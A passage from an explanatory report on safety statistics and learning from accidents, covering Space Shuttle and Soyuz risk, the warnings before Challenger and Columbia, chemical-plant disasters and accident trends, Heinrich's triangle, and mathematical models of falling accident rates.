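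The Shuttle's death rate per seat was more than 200,000 times the death rate per boarding on the world's airlines in 2018–22. The difference between the Shuttle and Soyuz could easily be due to chance, because each spacecraft has had only two fatal accidents. Counting seats instead of flights adds little evidence, because a crew usually survives or dies together.

Soyuz almost certainly became safer. Both of its fatal accidents happened within the first ten crewed flights. If the risk had stayed constant over 150 flights, the chance of both happening that early would have been about 1 in 250. The conclusion holds even though the ten-flight cutoff was chosen after the fact. But the record doesn't show how safe Soyuz became, because about 140 flights without a death are compatible with a risk as high as 1 in 47 per flight.

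The Shuttle's two losses, on its 25th and 113th flights, are too few to establish a trend. To show with 95% confidence that the risk was below 1 in 100 per flight, NASA would have had to fly about 300 times without a loss and without changing the design. That would have taken more than 60 years at the Shuttle's average pace.

### Estimates of the Shuttle's risk

NASA had so few Shuttle flights to go on that it had to estimate the risk by judgement and calculation. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger inquiry, reported in his appendix to its findings that estimates of the risk of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, with the higher risks coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose one. Feynman compared this with the record of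 earlier rockets, which had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 flights. He thought 1 in 50 was a more reasonable figure for mature rockets.

| Estimate | Risk of loss per flight | Losses expected in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| An early study by Wiggins | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Working engineers | about 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
| An early study by Weatherwax | 1 in 35 | 3.9 |
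| Later formal assessments | 1 in 234 to 1 in 90 | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| Actual record | 1 in 68 | 2 |

If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. The other estimates, from 1 in 234 to 1 in 35, all fit the record. NASA's distrust of such calculations may explain some of the managers' error. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything".

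In *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), NASA analysts used the risk model the agency had built up over 30 years of flights to recalculate the risk for the Shuttle as it was at earlier dates. Benjamin and colleagues give the result for the first flight as about 1 in 12, while a press account on collectSPACE gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. The press figures imply an average of 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights, but only one occurred. At those risks, the chance of no more than one loss was about one in four, so the estimates may be too high but are still consistent with the record.

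Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk fell in steps and hardly changed over the first 25 flights. On the smooth curve of Benjamin and colleagues, it should have fallen by about a third over those flights. Redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. It later rose by about 80%, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external fuel tank and more debris hit the Shuttle. Changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%. More flights did not by themselves make the Shuttle safer, and the large gains came after disasters had revealed the main dangers.

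A careful risk analysis would not have replaced those lessons. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that just before the Challenger accident, the shuttle's true risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown, because analysts did not yet know about some dangers and underestimated others.

### The warnings before Challenger and Columbia

Rockets burn enormous amounts of fuel in a few minutes, so a small fault can destroy the whole vehicle. In Go and colleagues' data, 31 of the 52 flights with launch-vehicle errors failed to put their payloads into orbit at all. With few minor accidents to learn from, anomalies on successful flights are especially valuable. Both Shuttle disasters followed anomalies that NASA knew about.

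Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the Shuttle's solid-fuel boosters. On several flights before the Challenger accident, hot gas had scorched or eroded them, and each time engineers studied the damage and concluded that the seals still had enough safety margin. The night before Challenger's final launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in unusually cold weather, but their managers overruled them. The next day, gas escaped through a joint and burned into the external tank, which ruptured.

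During Columbia's last launch, foam from the tank punctured the front edge of a wing, and hot gas entered the hole when the spaceplane reentered the atmosphere. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights. Go and colleagues classify such flights as successes with "latent errors", because the crews landed safely before anyone found the damage. Even Columbia's last launch was a success by the definition in McDowell's log, because it reached orbit.

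The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). On her account, when NASA's engineers and managers met an unexpected result, they analysed it, judged it acceptable and used it as the baseline for judging the next one. They did not knowingly gamble or break the rules, and each step looked reasonable, but over several years they came to accept damage that the original design did not allow. The board that investigated Columbia drew on her work and found a similar history with the foam.

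Charles Perrow, another sociologist, argued in the 1999 edition of his book *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan had put too much weight on culture and too little on power. He thought the engineers had not come to regard a cold launch as normal, and that managers under schedule pressure had overruled them. His objection is strong for the night before the launch, when the engineers did resist, but Vaughan's account better explains the preceding years, when many of the same engineers had accepted the damaged seals.

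Both explanations also start from disasters and look back for warnings. Most of the Shuttle's many anomalies never killed anyone. To find out whether accepting an anomaly was a sign of danger, investigators would need to know how many NASA accepted without harm, and how many it fixed that would have been harmless. The 24 flights without a loss before Challenger could not show NASA that accepting anomalies was safe either, because that record is compatible with a risk as high as about 1 in 8 per flight.

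## Do fewer routine accidents mean fewer disasters in chemical plants?

Chemical plants injure far fewer workers than they used to, but there is little sign that their worst accidents have declined as quickly. Having fewer small accidents lowers the risk of a disaster only if the two share causes. Before each Shuttle disaster, there had been minor damage of the same kind that later destroyed the spacecraft. Many chemical and oil companies instead tracked how many workers slipped, fell or cut themselves, and took a low number as a sign that the plant itself was safe.

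### Five disasters and what came before them

Workers at the BASF plant in Oppau, Germany, used small explosive charges to loosen fertiliser, a mixture of ammonium nitrate and ammonium sulphate that set hard in storage. They had done this perhaps 20,000 times without trouble before 21 September 1921, when part of a store holding about 4,500 tonnes exploded and killed more than 500 people. Even 20,000 safe blasts are compatible with a risk as high as 1 in 6,700 per blast. BASF had also recently changed how it dried the fertiliser, which probably made some of it easier to set off.

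In 1974, workers at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, removed a cracked reactor from a chain of six and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe. No qualified mechanical engineer had designed the pipe. It failed about two months later, on Saturday 1 June, when the offices were almost empty. A cloud of flammable vapour escaped and exploded, killing 28 people.

In July 1976 a reactor near Seveso, in northern Italy, overheated after the staff shut it down for the weekend. Its safety disc burst and released a cloud containing dioxin. Nobody died at once, but about 200 people developed chloracne, a severe skin disease, and the authorities evacuated more than 700. Other companies had already lost control of the same chemical reaction, including one at Bolsover in England, where a man died in 1968.

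The worst chemical accident happened at Bhopal in India in December 1984, when water entered a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous liquid used to make pesticide. The reaction heated the tank and drove gas out over the city. The tank's refrigeration had been switched off, and the equipment meant to neutralise or burn escaping gas was not ready for use. At least 3,800 people died soon afterwards, and later estimates of the death toll exceed 15,000. Three years earlier, a leak of another gas had killed a worker at the same plant.

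In March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with liquid fuel. The fuel spilled out of a vent stack and caught fire, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents over the previous decade, and that the liquid in the tower had risen too high in most earlier start-ups.

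The amount of warning before these disasters varied widely. BP's own staff at Texas City had seen the fault repeatedly. The makers of the chemical at Seveso would have had to learn from their competitors, and at Oppau the routine blasting had produced no small explosions to learn from. However, five famous disasters can't show the accident rate or how many plants had similar warnings and never exploded.

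### Are major accidents becoming rarer?

Four records give some idea of the trend. The European Commission's *The Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025) reports on a database of major accidents at about 11,000 sites with dangerous substances, and slides by Wood, from the EU's accident bureau, give an earlier average. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) gives accident counts for its Risk Management Program, which covers facilities that hold large amounts of listed chemicals. The insurance broker Marsh ranks the costliest property losses in oil, gas and petrochemicals. Inside Climate News' *Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* uses an advocacy group's count to describe a newer record from the Chemical Safety Board.

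Only the EU and EPA records come with a measure of exposure, the number of sites. Dividing by it gives the last column.

| Record | Earlier count | Later count | Accidents per 1,000 sites a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU major accidents | 33 a year, 2014–18 | 19 a year, 2019–21 | 2.8, then 1.7 |
| Accidents reported to EPA | 147 in 2014 | 81 in 2023 | 11.9, then 7.0 |
| New entries in Marsh's 100 largest losses | 8 in the edition to 2019 | 1 in the edition to 2025 | no exposure given |
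| Releases reported to the Chemical Safety Board | 83 in 2021 | 131 in 2025 | no exposure given |

The fall in Europe may be partly real. The Commission says there were 22 major accidents a year in 2019–22, but that figure matches the average for all 87 events in the database for those years, including 24 near misses. Only 62 were major accidents. The table leaves out 2022 because its count of six may be incomplete. A report can take two years to appear, and the database omits accidents still under investigation. Most accidents from 2019 to 2021 should have been in the database by 2025, but the pandemic may have reduced work at many plants in those years.

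The European rate is harder to judge over a longer period. Governments reported 178 accidents from 1984 to 1993 (about 18 a year), according to CORDIS's *The first ten years of MARS*. From 2000 to 2014, governments reported 421 major accidents (28 a year). The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2017)665* (2017) describes the number as stable over those later years, although the law came to cover more sites, which implies that the rate per site fell. But many of the extra sites were in countries that had just joined the EU and may have reported less thoroughly. The Commission also considers the figures from before 1991 unreliable.

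Deaths at European sites seem to have fallen after 2000, and governments reported no off-site deaths between 2005 and 2014. For 2019–22, the Commission reports 40 deaths in its text, one of them off-site, but its chart of deaths in major accidents adds up to 24. With numbers this small, one bad accident could reverse the trend.

### What the American figures measure

The American accident rate fell by 41% in nine years, a pace that would halve it about every 12 years. EPA takes the decline as evidence that companies' existing prevention programmes work. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), written by former EPA staff, objects that 335 accidents between 2014 and 2023 still affected people or property off site, and that 177 facilities had more than one accident. These figures are consistent with the decline, but they show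 that the programmes have often failed.

Most of the accidents in EPA's record are small. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* values the damage from 488 accidents between 2016 and 2020. The median was $50,000, the same value EPA gives to one worker's injury. The average was $5.5 million, and the largest accident, at about $700 million, caused a quarter of all the damage. This distribution has a heavy tail, though nuclear losses have a heavier one. The values imply that 18 workers died and nobody outside the plants did. EPA's series therefore mostly tracks routine accidents and could fall for years without any change in the risk of another Bhopal.

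The number of facilities is also a crude measure of exposure. Of the 11,740 facilities in EPA's analysis, only 1,658 made chemicals or refined oil. The others included farm suppliers, waterworks and refrigerated warehouses that use ammonia for cooling. A refinery and a refrigerated warehouse each count as one facility, though the refinery has far more equipment that can fail.

The Chemical Safety Board's accident count rose by more than half in four years, while EPA's fell over an earlier period. Both trends could be real, because the agencies cover different groups of facilities and accidents, as the trade magazine PCI points out, and the periods overlap only from 2021 to 2023. The Board's published record begins only in 2020, so companies may still be learning what they have to report.

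### The largest losses

Marsh's list is closer to a record of disasters, but the number of new losses varies widely between editions. Marsh's *100 Largest Losses in the Hydrocarbon Industry 1974-2019* (2020) found that eight of the hundred had happened in 2018–19. Two more joined the list for 2020–21, according to ProgramBusiness' *COVID-19 and effective business planning drive down major energy sector losses*. The next edition added 14, some of them from earlier years, and Marsh's *100 largest losses in the hydrocarbon industry 1974*, which runs to 2025, added one. If the hundred losses were spread evenly over the 52 years from 1974 to 2025, each two-year period would contain about four. Counts this low vary widely by chance, so an edition with few new losses is weak evidence of progress.

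In February 2010, eight weeks before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, Insurance Journal reported that Marsh had found "fewer and less-severe major losses" among oil and chemical companies, even as the industry grew.

The list also includes only physical damage and clean-up, not deaths, lost business or legal claims. Bhopal, where the gas killed thousands but left most of the plant standing, would count as a very small loss. Marsh doesn't divide the losses by output or by the value of the plants, so we can't tell from the list whether the rate of large losses fell, or by how much.

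Academic compilations go back further but have the same weakness. *Domino effect in process-industry accidents* (Abdolhamidzadeh and colleagues, 2011) covers 224 accidents from 1917 to 2009 in which one fire or explosion set off others. The list includes only accidents that someone wrote up, and nobody knows how many plants were running in 1917.

### A clearer fall in injuries

The injury record has a better denominator because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics divides injuries by hours worked. It recorded roughly 6.5 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in chemical manufacturing in 1990 and about 2 around 2020, a fall of about two-thirds, with the rate halving roughly every 18 years.

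Some of that fall may come from changes in how employers record injuries, including new federal rules in 2002. Contractors can also distort the rate for a single industry or site, because their injuries often count under another employer. All 15 people who died at Texas City were contractors.

EPA's accident rate fell at least as quickly as the injury rate, though over a shorter period. That is unsurprising if most of EPA's accidents involve little more than an injury or two. The largest losses, however, show no visible fall comparable to the fall in injuries. If disasters had declined as much as injuries, they would have become about two-thirds rarer since 1990 for the same amount of work. The available records are too poor to rule that out, but they provide little evidence for it.

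### Heinrich's triangle

The belief that fewer injuries mean fewer disasters goes back to H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that of 330 similar accidents, 300 would cause no injury, 29 a minor injury and one a major injury. Safety managers draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. *Heinrich's Pyramid*, an article by the insurer MEMIC, says that he studied more than 75,000 accidents and that Frank Bird later revised the idea using over 1.7 million.

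Minor accidents are common enough to count every month, so it would be convenient if halving them also halved major ones. This requires a stable ratio between the two and, according to *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle (2018)*, similar causes behind them. A city might have a stable ratio of bicycle thefts to murders for many years, but better bicycle locks would not prevent murders.

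Suppose a plant has 100 minor accidents a year, made up of 95 slips, falls and cuts and five small leaks of flammable gas. Only the leaks can cause an explosion, and one in 500 does, so the plant can expect one explosion a century. If managers reduce slips, falls and cuts from 95 to 35, minor accidents fall by 60% but the risk of an explosion stays the same. If they halve the leaks instead, minor accidents fall by only 2.5% but the risk of an explosion halves.

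Heinrich's ratio was for accidents of the same kind, but later users often dropped this condition. Nobody can check how well his data met it. *Heinrich Revisited (2020)*, a study of mining, notes that researchers have no access to his original records and don't know whether the records came from one company or a whole industry.

### Modern tests of the ratio

Marshall, Hirmas and Singer (2018), in *Heinrich's pyramid and occupational safety*, tested Heinrich's triangle on more than 50,000 Chilean workplaces and other economic units over 28 months. They modeled separately how many accidents each unit had and how those accidents divided between levels of severity. If Heinrich was right, the division should be about the same everywhere. It differed between industries and regions, so they rejected a single ratio. But with so much data, even a small difference can be statistically significant,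 and minor accidents could still be connected with major ones without a universal ratio.

The 2018 study of the triangle's existence found such a connection in records from more than 25,000 workplaces. Earlier accidents predicted a later death at the same workplace, though less serious accidents were weaker predictors than more serious ones. Whether the results formed a triangle depended on how the researchers sorted accidents by severity. Minor injuries can therefore help identify dangerous workplaces, but most fatal accidents at work kill one or two people, so the result may not apply to explosions.

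National figures are also evidence against a fixed ratio of injuries to deaths. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show that recorded injuries and illnesses in American private industry fell from about 5.0 to 2.7 per 100 full-time workers between 2003 and 2022. Over the same period, deaths at work fell only from about 4.0 to 3.7 per 100,000 workers. Growing underreporting of minor injuries may explain part of the difference. ISHN's *A new view of the great safety pyramid* reports Dave Rebbitt's stronger claim that managing minor incidents reduces only minor incidents.

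Linda Bellamy sorted about 23,000 Dutch accidents by hazard, such as falling from a ladder or touching a moving machine, and found a different triangle for each. In *Exploring the relationship between major hazard, fatal and non-fatal accidents through outcomes and causes* (2015), she drew the less sweeping conclusion that studying frequent small accidents can help prevent severe ones if both involve the same hazard. This fits both the Chilean and American results. Industries have different mixtures of hazards and so different overall ratios, and a workplace that controls a hazard badly will tend to have both small and large accidents from it.

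### Low injury rates before Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

Engineers distinguish personal safety, which concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which concerns keeping dangerous materials and energy under control inside equipment. After the Texas City explosion, BP appointed a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five American refineries. The panel reported in 2007 that BP had taken falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable, which had made it harder for the company to see the risk of a major accident.

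BP had better evidence of the risk of an explosion than its injury rate. Releases from the vent stack that didn't ignite were much more like the explosion than any sprained ankle was, but they didn't affect the injury rate because they injured nobody.

The Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that Transocean owned and operated for BP, had gone seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work. Company executives were on board to mark that record on 20 April 2010, when oil and gas surged up the well and exploded. Eleven people died, and the well leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. Transocean later called 2010 its best year for safety, based on its injury statistics.

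More relevant events also preceded the Deepwater Horizon explosion. Six weeks before it, gas and fluid entered the same well, and the crew took about half an hour to notice. In December 2009, the crew of another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, wrongly concluded from a pressure test that their well was sealed, and narrowly avoided a blowout. The Deepwater Horizon's crew never received the lessons from that incident, and they made a similar mistake with a pressure test on the day of the explosion.

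The two disasters show that a company can have a very good injury record while a well or a refinery unit is in serious danger, but two cases are too few to establish that a low injury rate makes an explosion more likely.

Process accidents may be better predictors of other process accidents. The American Chemistry Council, an industry group, counted 530 accidents at 258 chemical plants from 2004 to 2013. Ninety-nine of these plants had more than one accident and accounted for 70% of the total. Twenty-one had five or more. If the accidents had been spread at random across some 1,500 regulated chemical plants, about 75 plants would have had two or more, and almost certainly none would have had five or more. Some plants are clearly more accident-prone than others, though perhaps only because they are larger.

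### Are disasters inevitable in complex plants?

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that small accidents predict disasters. Perrow classed chemical plants and nuclear reactors as highly complex, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways designers and operators did not foresee. He also classed them as tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another so quickly that nobody has time to step in. He argued that in such systems several ordinary failures will sooner or later combine into a major accident, which he called "normal" because it follows from the design. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds more parts that can interact.

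On this view, managers can know how often valves stick and gauges fail and still not foresee which combination of failures will destroy the plant. But Flixborough and Texas City fit the theory only loosely, because the main cause of each was a single well-understood danger, a weak pipe at Flixborough and an overfilled tower at Texas City. Perrow himself came to think that poor management explained Bhopal better than complexity did. His theory is also hard to test, because he placed industries on his two scales by judgement and did not say how often normal accidents should happen.

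In the 1999 edition he asked why there had been so few Bhopals, and answered that a catastrophe needs an unlucky combination of circumstances as well as a serious accident. Two recent American accidents support him. When a corroded pipe ruptured at a Philadelphia refinery in 2019, the fires and explosions released more than 5,000 pounds of highly poisonous hydrofluoric acid and threw a 38,000-pound piece of equipment across a river. The Chemical Safety Board credited "favorable wind conditions" with sparing the neighbourhood, according to Inside Climate News. In 2018, an explosion at a refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, scattered debris around a tank of the same acid 150 feet away but did not puncture it. If luck decides so much of the outcome, the number of deaths is a poor measure of how close a plant came to disaster.

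A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow, which they called high-reliability organisations. Aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and a nuclear power station were complex and fast-moving but had very few serious accidents. Their staff trained constantly, checked each other's work and reported their own mistakes. In an emergency, the person who knew most could take charge, whatever their rank. Staff also treated a small failure as a sign that something might be wrong with the whole system.

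The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He had expected the high-reliability view to do better, but he found a series of near-accidents, including some that safety devices had helped cause, and officials who had hidden failures or explained them away. The Berkeley studies also chose organisations for their good records, so they cannot show how many others followed the same practices and still had a disaster. A refinery, unlike an aircraft carrier, has to make a profit and can save money by putting off maintenance. Marsh reports that refiners often cut maintenance budgets early when margins shrink.

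### When small accidents stop being useful

René Amalberti, a French physician and safety researcher, argued in *The Paradoxes of Almost Totally Safe Transportation Systems* (2001) that learning from small failures works best in moderately safe systems. As a system becomes safer, its managers remove the errors and faults that used to lead to accidents. Once the risk of disaster drops to around one in a million, the remaining accidents come from rare combinations of events, each of which looks harmless alone. Reports of single faults are then no longer much help in predicting the next disaster. Adding rules to suppress every small error may do harm, because operators lose practice in noticing and correcting errors.

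Amalberti's argument applies more to airlines than to chemical plants. In a later paper on health care, he and his colleagues ranked the chemical industry between road traffic and scheduled airlines for safety. American plants still report about 80 accidents a year to the EPA, and Marsh traces many large losses to failures in basic practices rather than to unfamiliar engineering problems. Such plants still have small failures that managers can learn from.

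What matters is which small failures they count. The expected number of disasters can be written as

expected disasters = n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + … + u,

where each n is the number of small accidents of one kind, each p is the chance that an accident of that kind becomes a disaster, and u is the number of disasters that arrive without any small accident first. The American nuclear regulator does something similar when it estimates how close each near-accident came to a core melt. For a slip on the stairs, p is practically zero. For an overfilled tower or an unnoticed flow of gas into a well, it may be small but is large enough to matter.

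The oil industry moved towards this approach after Texas City. In April 2010, the American Petroleum Institute published a standard for refineries and petrochemical plants that counts process failures separately from injuries. Its four levels, from most to least serious, are larger leaks, smaller leaks, events that come close to a leak, and weaknesses in maintenance or training. A fall in small leaks is good evidence that large ones have become less likely if both have the same causes, such as corrosion or poor maintenance.

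Even a good count of leaks doesn't capture hazards that don't cause leaks first. At Oppau, the routine blasting had given no warning before the explosion, and because the product had changed, most of the 20,000 safe blasts were evidence about a different material.

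## What do mathematical models of learning from accidents say?

Several mathematical models describe how an accident rate falls as people gain experience with a technology. They often fit past data about equally well but give very different forecasts. They also show how total accidents can keep rising while each use becomes safer.

### Four models of a falling accident rate

The best-known model came from engineers testing new machines. In 1964 J. T. Duane took test records and, at each failure, divided the total hours of testing by the number of failures so far. According to the online handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, these averages fell close to a straight line when he plotted them against test time on logarithmic scales. Such a line means a power law. In terms of the learning exponent b,

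failures up to time T = a × T^(1−b)

average failure rate so far = a × T^(−b)

current failure rate = (1 − b) × a × T^(−b),

where a sets the overall level. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.5. The machine has had 10 failures after 100 hours and 20 after 400, so the average has improved from one failure per 10 hours to one per 20. The current rate is only half the average, at one per 20 hours and then one per 40. Anyone who judges the machine by its whole record will think it twice as unreliable as it now is.

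The NASA paper *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing* explains that returns diminish because rare faults take longer to appear. It also offers a simpler account of the data, in which a brief group of early failures is followed by a constant failure rate. If a system fails ten times in its first 100 hours and once every 100 hours after that, its average falls from 10 failures per 100 hours to 1.9 by hour 1,000, although nothing has improved since hour 100. An average taken since launch can therefore keep falling long after learning has stopped.

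In the 1970s Larry Crow, a US Army statistician, turned Duane's line into a statistical model, Crow-AMSAA. The number of failures in this model has a Poisson distribution whose average follows the power law. In the example above, the expected number of failures between hours 100 and 400 is 10, but the actual number would usually be from 5 to 16. Analysts can also calculate the uncertainty in b. An estimate of 0.5 based on only ten failures has a 95% interval of about 0.15 to 0.76.

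Duffey and Saull (2007), in *Risk prediction for modern technological systems*, assume that the rate falls towards a floor that no amount of experience can lower:

rate = floor + (starting rate − floor) × e^(−kx),

where x is experience and k is the speed of learning. They put the floor at one failure per 100,000 to 200,000 hours of experience and the starting rate at one per 20,000 to 30,000.

In *Managing and predicting risk, safety and stability in a challenging world*, Duffey (2009) plots records as different as American car deaths, South African mining injuries and Canadian cataract operations on one "universal learning curve". Both axes run from 0 to 1, so the plot compares the shapes of the curves, not how many hours or years each improvement took. Duffey also lists two records with no significant learning, so the curve is evidently not universal. These are medical errors from 1975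 to 2005 and shipping losses, which were about one ship in a thousand each year in both 1800–1950 and 1972–97.

The fourth model ignores experience and has the rate fall by a constant percentage each calendar year:

rate = starting rate × e^(−ct).

Wheatley and colleagues fitted this one to reactor accidents.

Psychologists have had a similar argument about power laws and exponentials. For about 70 years they fitted power laws to how people get faster at a task with practice. Then, according to The Shape of Code's *where are we with models of human learning* (2021), a 1997 paper pointed out that they had been pooling data from different subjects, and that an exponential fitted individuals better. A national accident rate also pools many companies and many kinds of fault, so a smooth power law there is weak evidence that any one company's learning follows a power law.

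### Fitting the models to American roads

Cain's table is long enough to compare the power law with the calendar model. Dividing each year's deaths by that year's death rate gives the miles driven, and adding these up from 1900 gives cumulative mileage.

A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the death rate and cumulative mileage for every year from 1921 to 1995 gives a b of 0.50, almost the same as the earlier estimate from the two end points. The line accounts for 94% of the variation in the logarithm of the rate. A line fitted using the calendar year instead of mileage accounts for 98%, with the rate falling 3.3% a year and halving every 21 years.

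The two fits are so alike because of how use grows. If yearly use grows at a constant rate g, cumulative use soon grows at g as well. The power law then becomes

rate ∝ (e^(gt))^(−b) = e^(−bgt),

which is the calendar model with c = bg. While growth is steady, no amount of data can separate them. A forecaster can't tell whether people learned from each mile driven or whether better roads, cars and hospitals arrived at a steady pace regardless of the mileage.

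The models' predictions differ only when the growth rate changes. Cumulative mileage in the United States grew by 22% in 1922 but by only 4% in 1995. Under a power law with b = 0.5, the death rate should have fallen by 9% in 1922 and 2% in 1995. But the actual pace of decline hardly changed, since separate fits give a fall of 3.6% a year for 1921–60 and 3.7% for 1961–95. The power law can match this only if b rises from 0.39 in the first period to 0.82 in the second.

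Forecasting is a harder test of a model than fitting past data. Each forecast in the next table uses only death rates from the years in the first column. The rates are deaths per 100 million miles.

| Years fitted | Forecast for | Power law | Calendar model | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1921–40 | 1960 | 9.1 | 6.1 | 5.06 |
| 1921–60 | 1980 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 3.35 |
| 1921–75 | 1995 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.72 |
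| 1921–95 | 2025 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.10 |

The calendar model was much closer for 1960 and 1995, and the two models' errors were about the same size for the other two years, even though the power law had the unfair advantage of using the mileage people actually went on to drive. The power law's forecasts were too pessimistic every time. The calendar model erred in both directions, and its forecast for 2025 was almost 40% too low. The tests overlap and cover only one country's roads, so they don't show that calendar time is the better guide elsewhere. But they suggest that a forecast 20 or 30 years ahead can easily be wrong by a quarter or more, even with decades of good data.

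### When accidents rise although the rate falls

With steady growth and a power law, multiplying the accident rate by yearly use gives

accidents ∝ e^(−bgt) × e^(gt) = e^((1−b)gt).

Yearly accidents therefore grow at (1 − b)g. They rise whenever b is below 1, however fast use is growing. When use grows faster, experience builds up sooner and the accident rate falls faster, but the number of accidents also rises faster.

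Suppose use doubles every year. The next table gives the yearly changes for the exponents found earlier for reactors, roads and airlines, and for the break-even value of 1:

| Learning exponent b | Accident rate | Number of accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (reactor accidents, longer list) | −13% | +74% |
| 0.5 (American roads) | −29% | +41% |
| 1.0 | −50% | no change |
| 1.3 (US airlines) | −59% | −19% |

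At b = 0.5, if use doubled every year for ten years, the accident rate would fall to 1/32 of its starting level, but the number of accidents per year would be 32 times higher.

Growth is rarely so steady. When it slows, cumulative use grows faster than yearly use, and the more general rule is

growth in accidents = growth in yearly use − b × growth in cumulative use.

Between 1921 and 1972, American driving grew by about 6% a year and b was 0.39. The simple formula gives an increase in deaths of almost 4% a year, but deaths actually rose by just under 3% a year because cumulative mileage was growing by nearly 9%. If use stops growing, accidents fall as long as b is above zero.

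If the accident rate cannot fall below some floor, accidents grow as fast as use does once the rate is close to that floor, whatever the value of b.

### Which failures do organisations learn from?

In these formulas, every mile or flight contributes equally to learning. Several studies of individual organisations have examined where the learning comes from.

*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) studied organisations that launch rockets. It covered more than 4,600 launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail on later launches than those that had not. According to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Madsen and Desai found little significant learning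 from success, though they allowed that it might occur in other industries. Organisations also learned poorly from near misses. NASA barely investigated when foam struck a booster on an Atlantis flight in 2002, but after foam destroyed Columbia, the inquiry led to 29 recommended changes.

For airlines, the variety of past failures seems to matter more than their number. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, used 1,781 yearly records of US airlines from 1983 to 1997, which had an average of about four accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. Each extra event in an airline's recent past went with a rate only 1% lower. To measure variety, they sorted causes into 23 types and calculated

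variety = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

where each p is the share of causes of one type. An accident with two mechanical causes and one pilot error scores 0.64, and one with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10. An airline whose events were one standard deviation more varied, taken together, had a rate about 40% lower than average in later years.

Their explanation is that varied accidents push an airline to look for causes beyond individual error. At one airline, a pilot took off without de-icing the aircraft, and a mechanic left the covers off both engines' drives. The airline compared the two accidents and identified pressure to depart on time as a common cause. But the effect of variety is hard to separate from that of experience, because airlines with more past events also tended to have more varied ones (a correlation of 0.82).

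Haunschild and Sullivan also checked whether past errors of one type made errors of that type rarer, and found that they did only for accidents with a single cause. This is some evidence against the idea that an organisation has an accident, fixes the cause and moves on.

Organisations can also learn from each other's accidents. In the same data, airlines with many types of aircraft gained nothing from the variety of their own accidents, but their accident rates fell as the whole industry flew more miles. Industry mileage rises almost every year, though, so better aircraft could produce the same pattern. Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, studied the accident costs of the largest US freight railways from 1975 to 2001. Railways with accident rates near their target learned mainly from their own operations and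 accidents. Those with rates well above or below it learned less from their own experience and more from that of other railways.

Dahlin and Baum's *My Accident or Yours?* describes two ways to learn from accidents besides copying another company's response. Both depend on outside investigators, who may recommend changes after one accident or find a pattern across many that leads to new regulation.

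### Could the learning be a statistical illusion?

A common method in these studies can find learning where there is none. It uses an organisation's total successes and failures so far to predict whether its next attempt will fail. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, simulated 1,000 attempts with a constant 1% chance of failure, so there was no learning. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times, and the method found a statistically significant effect in about half of the runs.

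Part of the reason is that each failure comes at the end of an unbroken run of successes. By then, the organisation's count of successes has risen while its count of failures hasn't changed, so the regression links more successes with more danger. The failure count then has to offset this, which makes past failures appear to make the organisation safer. Another part of the reason is that running totals drift in a way that makes the usual significance tests too lenient.

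Bennett and Snyder list all three studies above among those with similar methods. Their criticism applies most strongly to Madsen and Desai, who used totals of both successes and failures. Madsen and Desai's main result, that organisations learn from failure and not from success, resembles what random data would produce. The criticism applies less to Haunschild and Sullivan, who counted only failures from the previous three years, which is close to what Bennett and Snyder recommend. Bennett and Snyder did not rerun any of these studies, and they say that the extra controls may have reduced the problem.

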